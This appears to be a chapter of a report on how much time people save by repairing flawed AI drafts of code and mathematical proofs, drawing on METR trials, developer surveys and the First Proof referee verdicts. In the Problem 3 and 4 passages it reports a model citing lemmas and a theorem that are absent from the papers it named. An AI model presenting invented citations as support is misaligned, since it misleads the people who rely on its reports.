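An unnecessary rewrite hardly matters when a computer checks the output with a full test suite. But a person who has already read the draft has to read the rewritten lines again, so a model's repair with low precision can take a lot of time to check even when it works.

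### What free tests leave out

In nearly all of these comparisons, a complete set of tests shows whether a program is correct, and running it doesn't count toward the budget. This helps selection, which requires only such a check. It also protects repair from its main danger, breaking a correct program, because the model edits only programs known to be wrong.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, work out what happens without that protection. Let *p* be the share of first answers that are correct, *r* the share of wrong answers that revision corrects, and *d* the share of right answers that it spoils. Revision changes the overall success rate by

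(1 − *p*)*r* − *pd*,

which is a gain only if *p* < *r*/(*r* + *d*). A model that corrects 20% of its wrong answers and spoils 5% of its right ones should revise only if fewer than 80% of its answers are right to begin with. With perfect tests, *d* is zero and revision can never lower the score.

Yang and colleagues counted the cost of every model call, including those used to criticize answers or choose between them. On 60 competition-mathematics problems, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash got 76.7% right with one answer and 80.0% after criticizing and revising it, at about ten cents per problem. Sampling three answers and picking one got 86.7% right, at about 18 cents per problem. On tasks that involved operating apps, where a wrong action can't simply be undone, regular self-review lowered the same model's success rate from 48.7% to 34.4%.

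Choosing without good tests also loses correct programs. Yang and colleagues had three candidate programs for each of 500 attempts at programming tasks. Keeping the program that passed the most public examples gave 453 correct submissions, while asking the model to choose gave 376. In 61 of the lost submissions, the model failed to name a program, and keeping any available one would have given a correct submission.

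Models that revise their own answers without outside feedback also tend to get stuck. Rance, Pizzati and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling*, found that 53.8% of runs on mathematics and game problems settled within four steps on a set of answers that they rarely left. Switching between two models freed many of these runs and produced 3.3 percentage points more correct answers than the same amount of independent sampling. *The Sequential Edge* (2025), however, claims that successive refinement beats independent sampling with a vote when both use equal compute. In *UniT* (2026), four successive versions of an image matched the best of ten independent ones, although that count leaves out the work of judging the images.

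A model can write its own tests, but they may be wrong. *Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging* (Prasad, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a faulty function that should return the next palindrome after a number. The input 120 doesn't expose the fault, because the function correctly returns 121. The input 123 does, but only if the test gives the correct answer, 131. Prasad and colleagues found that the inputs most likely to expose a bug are also the ones whose correct answers are hardest for models to predict. They therefore take a majority vote on each expected answer and keep an edit only if the program then passes more of the generated tests. On a set of subtle bugs, this raised a 7-billion-parameter model's success rate by 12.9 points over debugging without tests.

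When a person checks the outputs, two methods that generate the same number of programs can require different amounts of work. At GDPval's review times, a person would need days to read 20 outputs, while a test suite can check 20 programs in seconds. Repair could have an advantage here that these experiments can't detect, because someone who has read a draft closely enough to reject it may already have found the error, but would have to read a new sample from the beginning.

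## How much do programmers gain from code that is almost right?

Programmers often say that failing code is useful to them, but those who work with it don't reliably finish sooner. The results differ partly because researchers measure the gain in different ways. Some ask programmers to rate a draft, and others ask reviewers to estimate how long a fix would take. Timed trials also count the time programmers spend writing prompts, reading the output and abandoning drafts that can't be fixed.

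### What programmers call useful

Dibia and colleagues, whose study supplied the digit counter, recruited 49 professional programmers at a large technology company. Each worked through 12 HumanEval problems. For each problem, they saw the unit tests, a correct reference solution and a program by one of five models. They answered three questions on five-point scales: whether the two programs did the same thing, how useful the model's program would be as a starting point, and how much effort it would take to correct.

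Dibia and colleagues dropped three participants who had answered unusually fast and done worse than chance. The other 46 gave 552 ratings of 290 programs, so most programs had two ratings, which the researchers averaged.

Of the 77 programs that passed the tests, the programmers rated 75 at least "somewhat useful". They gave the same rating to 90 (42%) of the 213 that failed, so more than half of the 165 programs rated useful had failed the tests.

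Programmers would not see this 42% rate in ordinary work. Dibia and colleagues wanted to study programs that passed the tests but looked unlike the reference solution, or failed the tests but looked similar to it. The largest model produced such programs on about 30% of problems, so the researchers chose their 60 problems to raise the share to two thirds. Half of the increase came from programs that failed but looked similar, which are the most likely near misses. The models were versions of CodeGen and Codex, which are long out of date, and current models rarely fail problems this easy.

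The ratings suggest that programmers judge a draft by how much work it leaves them. Perceived usefulness tracked the perceived effort of fixing a program (a correlation of 0.94, where 1 is a perfect match) more closely than it tracked perceived accuracy (0.87). The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the questionnaire may have contributed to it, because the programmers rated usefulness and effort one after the other. Someone who has just rated a program useless will probably avoid saying that it needs little work.

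Dibia and colleagues also tried to predict effort from the number of single-character changes that separate a program from the reference solution, which a computer can count without human raters. This worked less well than they expected. Edit similarity had a correlation of 0.48 with perceived effort, compared with 0.62 for whether the program passed the tests. One likely reason is that a correct program can look nothing like the reference and still need no repair.

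The two measures correlated with usefulness more strongly together than separately. Dibia and colleagues combined them into a score that gives passing programs full marks and failing ones credit for their similarity to the reference. Its correlation with usefulness was 0.70, 14% higher than for test results alone.

The programmers in this study estimated the effort of repairing the faulty programs but didn't repair them. They saw the correct program next to the faulty one, so they didn't have to discover that a minus sign crashes the digit counter or work out why. Their ratings therefore measure how useful a draft looks to someone who already knows what is wrong with it. More than half of the programmers had also never used an AI coding assistant.

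Engineers at IBM were similarly positive about a tool that translates code from one programming language to another. In *Perfection Not Required?* (2021), they were eager to use it even though it was imperfect, and they expected it to speed up their work. They could also see how confident the model was and look at alternative translations.

*Better Together?* (Weisz, Muller and colleagues, 2022) then tested whether such drafts improve the finished code. In the study, 32 software engineers translated two data structures from Java to Python: a trie, which stores words letter by letter, and a priority queue, which returns the most important item first. Each engineer worked once alone and once with translations from TransCoder, a model that gets 30% to 70% of its translations right, depending on the languages and the number of tries.

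The engineers' code contained fewer errors when they had the drafts. This is evidence for repair, because the engineers had to produce code and the drafts were often wrong. Weisz and colleagues also gave some engineers one translation and others five, and varied the quality of the translations. The number of translations changed how the engineers worked more than the quality did.

The results may not apply to other tasks. A data structure consists of mostly independent methods, so an engineer can fix one broken method and keep the rest. A proof or a tightly connected program may have no parts that can be repaired separately. Weisz and colleagues also gave engineers a set amount of time for each task, so they found a gain in quality but could not show that anyone would have finished sooner. TransCoder is also much weaker than today's models.

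### How long would a fix take?

METR's *Research Update* (August 2025) is one of the few sources for an estimate of the repair ratio ρ for AI-written code. METR took 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. One task was to write a function that splits text by the characters a reader sees, so that a family emoji made of several hidden parts counts as one character. The tasks had taken human developers between 20 minutes and four hours each, and 1.3 hours on average.

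An agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early-2025 model, attempted the same tasks. It submitted each result as a pull request, a proposed change that a project's maintainers review before merging it. Its code passed the tests, which the agent couldn't see, in 38% of runs, give or take 19 percentage points.

METR's staff then read 15 of the submissions, and none was ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed the tests.

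| Problem found in review | Submissions that failed the tests (11) | Submissions that passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function wrong or missing | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other poor code quality | 64% | 50% |

The reviewers estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make a submission mergeable. The average was 26 minutes for the four submissions that had passed the tests, which implies about 48 minutes for the 11 that had failed. Dividing these times by the 1.3 hours for the original work gives a repair ratio of about 0.54 overall, 0.33 for submissions that passed and 0.61 for those that failed. The overall ratio is close to the 0.5 assumed for GDPval.

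These numbers are weak evidence, because the lower ratio is based on four submissions and METR calls the estimates very rough. The reviewers had not written the original code, so a maintainer who knows the project's rules might be quicker. But the reviewers had the finished human version to compare with, as did the raters in Dibia and colleagues' study. Someone who had to find the faults without it would probably need longer.

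The table also suggests why a repair might take so much less time than the original task. Missing documentation and bad formatting are easy to see, and a developer can correct them without tracking down a subtle bug. The ratio of 0.33 therefore mostly reflects the time it takes to finish working code, and is a poor guide to how long it takes to debug a program that gives the wrong answer.

Even on METR's estimates, repair would not always save time. The average fix leaves 36 of the original 78 minutes for writing the prompt, waiting and reading the result. A developer who needs longer than that would finish sooner by writing the code alone. For submissions that pass the tests, the limit is 52 minutes. METR's estimates may already include some of the reading, which would raise these limits.

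In March 2026 METR published a larger review, this time by project maintainers. Four maintainers from three Python projects judged 296 AI-written patches for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems. The patches came from five models, all of which now have successors. The newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Nearly 90% of the AI patches had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

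METR also mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had merged years earlier, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. After adjusting for this strictness, METR estimated that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Some rejected patches had only style problems, while others broke code elsewhere or didn't solve the problem at all.

A patch that passes the tests may therefore still need repair. METR also checked whether finished work might fail the tests. The maintainers reviewed failed patches for 27 of the problems and would have accepted a patch for only one of those problems. But a patch that isn't ready to merge can still be close to ready.

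The maintainers also estimated how close each patch was to being mergeable. On average across the models, the share of problems with a passing patch was 34.9 percentage points higher than the share with a patch the maintainers would merge. When METR instead counted every passing patch that was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable, the gap shrank to 23.8 points. Assuming that the maintainers rated all the patches they accepted above 80%, nearly a third of the rejected patches were above it too.

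By the same calculation, a little over half of the human patches that the maintainers rejected were nearly done, while most of the rejected AI patches were further from finished. Like Epoch's rubric scores, these percentages don't measure repair time.

In METR's comparison of two models, Claude Opus 4 wrote hardly more mergeable patches than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But on many problems where the older model had failed the tests, the only fault in the newer model's patches was bad code quality, an improvement that a hit rate doesn't capture. Someone who could only accept or reject patches would have gained little from the newer model, while someone who could tidy up the code would probably have gained more.

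The agents in this study had one try and no feedback, and METR thinks better prompting could remove many of the faults. Nobody timed a repair, and METR suggests that a future study compare how long people and AI agents take to reach a finished patch.

### What do timed trials find?

Weisz and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Xu and colleagues gave Python programmers a tool that turned plain English into code. The programmers mostly liked it, but the experimenters detected no difference in speed or correctness.

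Trials of automatic bug fixes, which began before large language models, show one way this can happen. Cambronero, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing Developer Use of Automatically Generated Patches*, gave 12 doctoral students with programming experience two bugs to fix in unfamiliar C programs. Half the group received the exact line that contained each bug. The other half received five patches for that line from Prophet, a program that generates candidate fixes and keeps those that pass the tests. All five passed, but only one was correct.

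The patches didn't help. Both groups fixed about the same number of bugs and took about the same time to submit a first answer. Of the 12 submissions from participants with patches, seven used a supplied patch unchanged, one changed a single comparison in a patch, and four contained the participant's own fix. Most participants who used a supplied patch chose a wrong one.

So most participants tried selection without a good way to recognize the correct patch. The tests couldn't distinguish it from the other four, and the researchers had warned everyone that a patch could pass the tests and still be wrong. For one bug, the right fix was to remove a whole branch of the program, but participants spent only about 3% of their time on patches that made such a large change. They spent most of their time trying to understand the bug and the surrounding code, which they would have had to do even without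 patches.

An earlier trial had a better result. As Cambronero and colleagues describe it, Tao and colleagues (2014) asked developers to fix five Java bugs in two hours. Some received one automatically generated patch per bug, and others learned only which method contained each bug. High-quality patches, which were correct for three of the five bugs, raised the number of correct fixes.

Differences between the two trials could explain this. Tao and colleagues' participants had a single patch to read, and it was more often right. The patch also pointed them to a particular line, which the comparison group did not have. In Cambronero and colleagues' later trial, the comparison group already had the line. A flawed patch may help partly by showing a developer where to look, which an error message or a search tool could sometimes do too. But the later trial had only six people in each group and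 two bugs, so it could have detected only a very large benefit.

Patches of this kind change one line, while a current AI agent can write a whole feature. METR ran the best-known trial of such tools in early 2025. According to Libnanews' *Developers* (2026), it had 16 experienced developers work on 246 tasks in large open-source projects they had known for five years on average. For each task, a random draw decided whether the developer could use AI.

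Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, according to METR (2026), an account of this trial and its successor. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% longer, so the size of the slowdown is uncertain. The average also combines everything the developers did with AI. They may have accepted some outputs unchanged, repaired others and discarded the rest, and the average doesn't show how much time each of these took.

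The 18 tasks in METR's code review came from projects in this trial, so the two results can be combined. A task that takes 78 minutes by hand would take about 93 minutes with AI at the trial's average slowdown. If 42 of those minutes went on repairing a draft, the other 51 would have gone on prompting, waiting and reading, which seems like a lot. Perhaps the developers discarded many drafts and wrote the code themselves, or real repairs took longer than METR's reviewers guessed.

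METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. This time the returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI, and the new ones took 4% less. The confidence intervals run from 38% less to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones, so either result could be due to chance.

METR thinks the true saving was probably larger, because the developers who expected the most from AI didn't take part. Many didn't want to do half of their work without it. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off some developers.

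The task times are also hard to trust. Some developers ran several agents at once or worked on something else while an agent was busy, and had trouble saying how long a task had taken. Some were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI. METR believes that developers in early 2026 gained more from AI than those in its first trial, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much more.

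A larger experiment also found a gain, using a different measure. Libnanews describes a February 2025 paper that combines three trials at Microsoft, Accenture and another large American company. The companies gave a random selection of 4,867 developers access to GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. Developers who used it completed about 26% more tasks per week. The number of completed tasks doesn't measure the quality of the code or how much repair it needed afterwards. The estimates for the individual companies are also imprecise.

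The programmers' familiarity with their projects may partly explain the difference between this gain and METR's 19% loss. METR's first group knew their projects so well that they could write a change quickly, so a draft had to be very good to save them time. Someone newer to a project may gain more from a flawed draft.

All of these trials used tools that are now out of date, and models have improved quickly, so the early-2025 slowdown is poor evidence about current ones. It is better evidence that programmers can choose to use a tool that slows them down.

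### How can a useful draft still cost time?

Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take an hour by hand, and a model's draft fails on every one. Four drafts are near misses that take half an hour each to repair. The other six are unusable, so the programmer has to do those tasks from scratch. If writing the prompt and reading the draft takes 15 minutes per task, the total is 150 + 120 + 360 = 630 minutes, compared with 600 minutes without the model.

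The programmer in this example could truthfully call four of the ten drafts useful, since each saved 15 minutes even after the time spent reading it. Participants in Dibia and colleagues' study called about the same proportion of failing programs useful. But the six hopeless drafts took 90 minutes, more than the 60 minutes the useful ones saved. If the programmer could give up on a hopeless draft after five minutes instead of 15, the total would fall to 570 minutes, and the same ten drafts would save time overall.

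When someone judges a draft also matters. Dibia and colleagues asked whether a program already on the screen would be a useful starting point, which leaves out the time spent producing and reading it. A draft can therefore be worth repairing even if asking for it was a mistake. A timed trial includes that time because it starts before the programmer knows what the model will write.

The ratings and the slowdown are therefore compatible. The ratings and METR's repair estimates give some reason to expect that, once a programmer has a failing draft, fixing it will often be quicker than starting again. But to judge whether to ask for a draft in the first place, the programmer would also need to know how often drafts turn out to be hopeless and how long it takes to notice.

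In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 66% of developers complained about AI answers that are "almost right, but not quite", according to The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever but trust is slipping*. This was the most common frustration. The survey result fits the idea that near misses are slow to review, because a developer can reject obvious nonsense at a glance but has to read plausible code closely. It doesn't show that these answers were worse than no answer, since a developer could find them annoying and still finish sooner.

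ITmedia's *PythonでもSQLでもない、2026年「最も使う言語」* (2026), a Japanese summary of the newest edition, from October 2026, gives no updated figure for almost-right answers. It reports that nearly half of respondents trust AI when they can check its work, but only 6.6% trust it with important decisions. Neither edition used a random sample. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) explains that respondents volunteer and that frequent Stack Overflow users are more likely to see the survey.

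Developers in other surveys report both faster coding and more repair. JetBrains, which sells programming tools, surveyed 28,945 developers for its 2026 report. IT之家's *全球近 3 万开发者洞察* (2026) says that 76% of regular AI users felt they wrote code faster. But 58% of developers said they had to spend more time reviewing AI output, and 42% said they spent more time correcting or rewriting it. Among developers with one or two years' experience, 60% thought the AI's solutions were better than their own, compared with 47% of those with at least 16 years' experience.

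A poll by the software company Atlassian found a similar mixture. ITPro's *‘Speeding up coding alone won’t translate into business outcomes’* reports that 87% of the developers polled said AI helped them write code faster, but two thirds had to spend time fixing errors, and half spent at least four hours a week managing the output. The share who said AI saved them ten hours or more a week fell from 68% to 25% in a year, even though the models had improved. The developers may have become more realistic, or they may have spent more time checking and fixing code. Self-reported savings don't show which, and METR's first trial found that developers' estimates of their own speedup were unreliable.

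That unreliability helps explain how the slowdown in the trial was possible. METR's developers could use AI on half of their tasks, but they didn't have to. If they had known in advance which tasks AI would slow down, they could have done those by hand and lost no time. So they must have misjudged some tasks or kept working on drafts they should have dropped, unless they accepted the extra time for other reasons. Some may have enjoyed the work more. Others may have used the time to write better code, since a few developers in the second trial told METR that the quality of their work, or the number of tests they wrote, differed when they could use AI.

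Developers did have some sense of which tasks AI would speed up, though. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalyzed the data from the second trial and estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that the developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The developers made these predictions before they knew whether they would be allowed to use AI, so the results couldn't have influenced the predictions. If the difference is real, developers who use AI only on the tasks where it looks most promising can expect a larger speedup than the average.

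## What do mathematicians and scientists gain from flawed drafts?

A programmer can usually write the code without the model, so a flawed draft saves some hours at best. A mathematician may never solve an open problem alone, so a wrong proof can be worth a lot if it contains an idea the mathematician lacked.

### A proof that its own reviewer rejected

*AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system in which a team of AI agents works on a mathematician's problem. Some agents write proofs and others review them. A report counts as finished only when every reviewer has approved it.

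Marc Lackenby, an early user, tried the system on Problem 21.10 of the Kourovka Notebook, a collection of open questions in group theory. Mathematicians often describe a group by a presentation, which lists generators and the relations they must satisfy. A presentation of a finite group is "just finite" if removing any one relation makes the group infinite. For example, the group with three elements has a presentation with one generator *a* and the relation *a*³ = 1. Without that relation, the powers of *a* never repeat and the group is infinite, so this presentation is just finite. If we add the redundant relation *a*⁶ = 1, the presentation is no longer just finite, because removing either relation leaves a finite group. The problem is whether every finite group has a just finite presentation.

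Lackenby entered the question, and the system started one line of work to prove the claim and another to disprove it. An agent ran a computer search, found two presentations that lacked the "just finite" property, and worked out a general way to make more. This didn't settle the question, since a group with such a presentation may also have one that is just finite. The agent submitted its report anyway, and during the review another agent noticed a method that might prove the claim. The first agent then gave up on disproving the claim and wrote a proof of it. A reviewer found a flaw in this proof, so the system gave it to Lackenby marked as incorrect.

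Lackenby read it anyway and found what he called a "really, really clever proof strategy". When he read the reviewer's criticism, he realized he knew how to fill the gap. He explained the correction, and the system wrote a complete proof that the answer to the problem is yes. He then generalized the result, added examples and sent the paper back for a last review, which found two minor issues for him to fix.

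Selecting only correct outputs would have left nothing here, because the only proof was wrong and labeled as wrong. The repair also shows how people and models can share the work. A reviewer agent found the error, Lackenby knew how to correct it, and the system did the writing.

The case doesn't show that repair was better than running the system again. Zheng and colleagues report no repeat runs, so the system might have found a complete proof on its second try, and they don't say how long Lackenby spent on his part. They also chose which cases to present, and they write that other users found the tool less effective for their work.

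A failed attempt can also help even if nobody repairs it. Another user, Semon Rezchikov, explored an approach with the system and reached a dead end. He said that he could easily have spent a week on it by himself, but "instead I just moved on". The week is his own estimate. He saved that time only if the approach was hopeless, and the model's failure is fairly weak evidence that it was.

### A repair in six parts

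*AI Mathematician as a Partner in Advancing Mathematical Discovery* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a much longer repair than Lackenby's, for which he had to supply one idea. The paper's AI system, AIM, had attempted four research problems. It solved two by itself, completed the main proof of a third and left a substantial gap in the fourth.

The fourth problem concerns an elastic material with a regular pattern of tiny inclusions that behave like a fluid. Homogenization replaces such a material with a uniform one that behaves almost the same way. The task was to find the equation for the uniform material and prove how quickly the error shrinks as the pattern gets finer.

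The researchers divided the problem into six parts. They did the first two by hand because AIM made mistakes in the long symbolic calculations and didn't understand the second part well enough. For two other parts, they corrected and filled in AIM's drafts. AIM nearly completed a proof of another part, though the researchers also derived that result themselves.

The error estimate was the hardest part. AIM produced a convincing proof that relied on a property it had not justified. The expert suspected that the property was true and asked AIM to prove it, but AIM failed. The expert then gave it the definitions of several mathematical tools, without knowing whether any would help, and AIM found a proof using one of them, Schauder theory. The finished proof, nearly 17 pages long, shows that the error is at most proportional to the square root of the pattern's spacing, so making the pattern four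 times finer halves the bound.

AIM itself had proposed the crucial property during its first, unsuccessful attempt, so one of the most useful things in the failed draft was a claim it hadn't proved. The repair may still have been slower than working without AIM. The researchers did a third of the parts themselves, but they intervened as little as possible because they wanted to see what AIM could do, and people in a hurry would have stepped in sooner.

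### How often is a wrong proof worth repairing?

Neither case shows how often a failed proof contains something worth saving. To find out, somebody has to grade all the outputs, including the bad ones.

The First Proof project has come closest to doing this. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) released ten questions from their unpublished research and kept the answers encrypted for a short time. Experts later judged about five of an internal OpenAI model's answers correct, according to Shurui Liu's *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). A majority of assessors accepted six answers from Aletheia, a Google DeepMind research agent. Aletheia released no solution to the other four problems (*RMA*, 2026), so the experts had less to read.

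Aletheia gave two answers to one of the ten questions. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) reports that the first contains a well-hidden fatal error and the second is valid. In this case, selection was the right method for anyone who could tell which answer was valid.

The second batch had formal grading. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran four publicly available AI systems on ten new problems and recruited 30 expert referees. Without knowing which system had written each output, the referees gave 39 outputs one of four verdicts: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions or reject.

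The line between minor and major revisions nearly defines a near miss. A proof with an error or gap needed only minor revisions if referees judged that a mathematician who knew the field could fix it so reliably that nobody would need to check the fix. A correct proof with bad citations or poor writing received the same grade.

Seven of the ten problems had at least one output that was flawless or needed minor revisions. For two more, the best outputs needed major revisions, meaning that the approach might work but that a person would have to put substantial effort into repairing it. The last was Problem 4, where the referees rejected all four outputs. These are the verdicts on the first four problems:

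| Problem | ProofCouncil | UCLA's system | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | Princeton's system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Computability theory | Minor revisions | Minor revisions | Minor revisions | Reject |
| 2. Discrete geometry | Minor revisions | Minor revisions | Minor revisions | Reject |
| 3. Discrete probability | Minor revisions | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 4. Metric geometry | Reject | Reject | Reject | Reject |

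No output on these problems fell between minor revisions and rejection. The referees complained mostly about missing credit, wrong citations and confusing exposition in the seven better outputs, so the mathematics needed little repair. Technical faults probably lowered the Princeton system's score, but even without that system, the outputs divide into seven that were nearly ready and five that were not worth repairing. *ProofCouncil* (2026) reports a similar split over the whole batch. Of its system's nine outputs, six needed minor revisions at most, one needed major revisions and the referees rejected two.

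If this pattern is typical, a proof like the one Lackenby rescued is unusual. But the referees were judging whether a proof could be saved, and a rejected proof can still contain a useful idea. ProofCouncil's attempt at Problem 4 went beyond the existing literature and included some of the ideas in the author's solution, but not the most novel one.

### Why one missing lemma can be the whole problem

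The referees noticed that the systems often wrote out the routine steps in great detail and passed quickly over the hardest one. This makes the drafts harder to repair, because most of the work can remain even when nine pages out of ten are right.

Problem 3 shows how hard a flawed draft can be to repair. Several coins each land heads with probability *p* and have weights that add up to 1. For which values of *p* is the total weight of the heads at least *p* with probability at least *p*, whatever the weights are? ChatGPT 5.5 Pro reduced the main case to two lemmas and cited published work for both, but neither appears there. Even a slightly weaker version of the first lemma would imply a form of an open conjecture. The referees thought that conjecture likely to be at least as hard as the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture, which mathematicians have only partly proved in almost 40 years. Anyone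 who tried to repair the draft by proving the first lemma would have taken on a harder problem than the original.

On Problem 4, the same model quoted a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove and attributed it to an earlier paper by the problem's author. The paper contains no such theorem, and no proof remains once the false citation is removed.

ProofCouncil's answer to the coin problem was a much better starting point. It was correct but incomplete, and its main tool was an instance of the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture in different notation. ProofCouncil didn't notice this, but a reader who did could have used a published partial result to extend the answer to every *p* up to 10⁻⁴⁶. These probabilities are extremely small, but the problem's authors got no further in their own proof, and they considered spotting the connection their main contribution.

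A flawed proof may also have several errors. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses as test material 13 flawed proofs from First Proof, in which referees had identified 24 errors. It left out proofs on which the referees disagreed, so the average number of errors may be different for other flawed proofs. But someone who repairs the first error they find should probably keep looking for others.

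### Is reading the drafts worth the time?

Reviewing a proof can take much less time than finding one, so asking for a draft can be worthwhile even if the draft will probably fail. Two or three referees reviewed each output in First Proof's second batch, and they did most of this work at a two-day meeting. If they worked for the whole meeting, each review took between half and three quarters of a day. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro needed about 40 minutes to produce an answer. The contributor of Problem 10 estimated that a strong graduate student in the field would need two or three weeks to solve it.

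A hit rate of roughly 4% to 9% would be enough to save that student time under the break-even rule used for GDPval, (*M* + *R*)/*H*. GDPval's office tasks required 28%. The threshold is higher, at roughly 18% to 26%, for Problem 4, which took its author about two weeks at a third of his working time.

These thresholds are probably too low for an unsolved problem, because the referees had a human solution to compare with. Zheng and colleagues warn that an expert may need days to check a 20-page proof that a system wrote in minutes.

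### What the large collections count

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an internal model. Liu reports that they came from about 4,000 attempted problems and formed 372 families of related results, and that about half were unverified at the time. Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Those 17 are about 2% of the total, so the share with mistakes is at least that, and it could be much higher because so many results were still unchecked.

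But many of the mistakes in the collection may be repairable. Liu writes that OSVerify, a checking tool developed by his collaborators, found a nontrivial mistake in each of 11 OpenAI preprints on central problems. One of its agents proposes errors and another checks which are real. OpenAI's internal review had missed the mistakes, but the main conclusions still held after revision. A grader who accepted only correct proofs would have rejected all 11 preprints, although someone able to repair them could have kept every main result.

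Liu says experts confirmed the mistakes. But he has an interest in the tool's success, and the preprints were not a random sample, so the finding needs independent confirmation. He also doesn't say how much work the revisions took.

Other large tests count only finished results. Many use problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, which Thomas Bloom has collected on a website. Aletheia went through 700 that the site listed as open, and human experts evaluated its answers. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) counts 13 problems as addressed, five with apparently new proofs and eight with solutions Aletheia found in the literature. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* counts four new proofs and nine solutions from the literature, and *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) also counts four new solutions, perhaps because one apparent discovery turned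 out to be known already. *From Solvers to Research* cautions that 13 out of 700 isn't a success rate for proofs, since it includes solutions found in the literature and some of the "open" problems weren't open.

Finding an old solution is useful in itself, and a mathematician can easily check it by opening the paper. For example, *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), a collection of cases from OpenAI, lists ten problems whose published solutions were missing from the Erdős Problems website.

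Quanta Magazine also reports that a later DeepMind agent resolved nine of 353 open Erdős problems, at a few hundred dollars per problem. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) tested models on 68 open problems chosen in advance, with a budget of $300 per problem, and required every solution to pass formal verification. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, and four other models solved none.

With hit rates this low, even a small share of near misses would matter. If a specialist could complete one in 20 of GPT-6 Astra's 66 failures, repair would produce about three more solutions, more than the model found alone. Formal verification only accepts or rejects a proof, so it can't show whether one in 20 is realistic.

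### Why are repairs slower when only an experiment can reveal the error?

A mathematician can find an error in a proof by reading it, since everything that makes the proof right or wrong is on the page. Liu points out that mathematics has no "physical-world noise". A scientist's draft can be well reasoned and still be wrong about the world, and rereading it may not reveal the error.

Some scientific work does allow quick repairs. If a model writes code to analyze a data set and mixes up two columns, a scientist who notices can correct the code and run it again in a minute. Repairs are harder when a draft proposes something to build, grow or measure.

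Suppose a model generates a recipe for cheap, strong concrete. Engineers commonly test concrete 28 days after pouring it, and the first batch turns out too weak because one of its five ingredients is wrong. If the engineers know how to correct each ingredient but not which one is wrong, trying the corrections one at a time takes three more batches on average, or 12 weeks. Their own work might total a couple of days.

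They could instead pour five batches at once, each with one correction, and find the right recipe in four weeks. This is still repair, since the model wrote none of the five recipes, but the last step is as simple as selection. Whether it is practical depends on how much a batch costs.

Drawing a new recipe doesn't avoid the delay, because it needs its own 28-day test. So the choice between repairing and drawing again depends mostly on which is more likely to pass the next test, much as it did for the programs in Olausson and colleagues' experiments. An engineer saves the most time by seeing at a glance that the recipe has too much water and correcting it before pouring any concrete.

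Experimental results can also be wrong. A good recipe can fail because somebody mixed the batch badly, and an engineer who trusts the result may spend months trying to fix a recipe that already worked. Repeating the test reduces this risk, but it uses more material and takes another month if it has to wait for the first result.

For the same reasons, it's risky to assume that a biologist or a chemist would gain as much from a flawed draft as Lackenby did. Controlled laboratory trials are better evidence of how much they would gain.

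### The failures nobody writes up

People publish successful repairs but usually leave no record of an afternoon spent on a useless proof. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026), a survey of open problems that mathematicians claim to have solved with AI, therefore treats its list as evidence about the kinds of claims people make, not as a definitive count of problems solved.

Counting the unreported failures can reverse the conclusion. Suppose a repaired draft saves a mathematician about 40 working days, and each useless draft takes half a day to read and reject. The time saved by one success then equals the time lost on 80 failures. A mathematician who read 20 useless drafts before the success would still save 30 days overall, but one who read 200 would lose 60. A paper that described only the success would not show which of these had happened.

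Other people also have to do some of the reading. Bloom told Quanta Magazine that people without much mathematical training now post AI-generated papers of 100 to 200 pages that no human has read. Kevin Barreto, a student, had been trying AI models on Erdős problems with a friend. On Christmas morning 2025, he announced what they believed was the first such problem that a language model had solved autonomously. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős himself had published a resolution in 1977.

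Few people keep a log of the work they did not end up using, but automated systems do. Danus, an agent system that Liu helped develop, stores every intermediate fact that its checker accepts. In one run of about five days it established 3,157 facts, and the main theorem needed 499 of them. Its successor, Pharos, established 273 in another project and used four in the final proof. These figures leave out the drafts that the checker rejected. People may waste less effort than these systems do.

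First Proof and *FrontierMath Erdős* avoid much of the bias by fixing the list of problems beforehand and reporting the failures. But they have their own bias, and their results may understate how well AI does on the easier questions that take up most of a mathematician's week. First Proof's organizers tried several models on the second batch of ten problems in advance, and none solved any.

### Will mathematicians still have to repair proofs?

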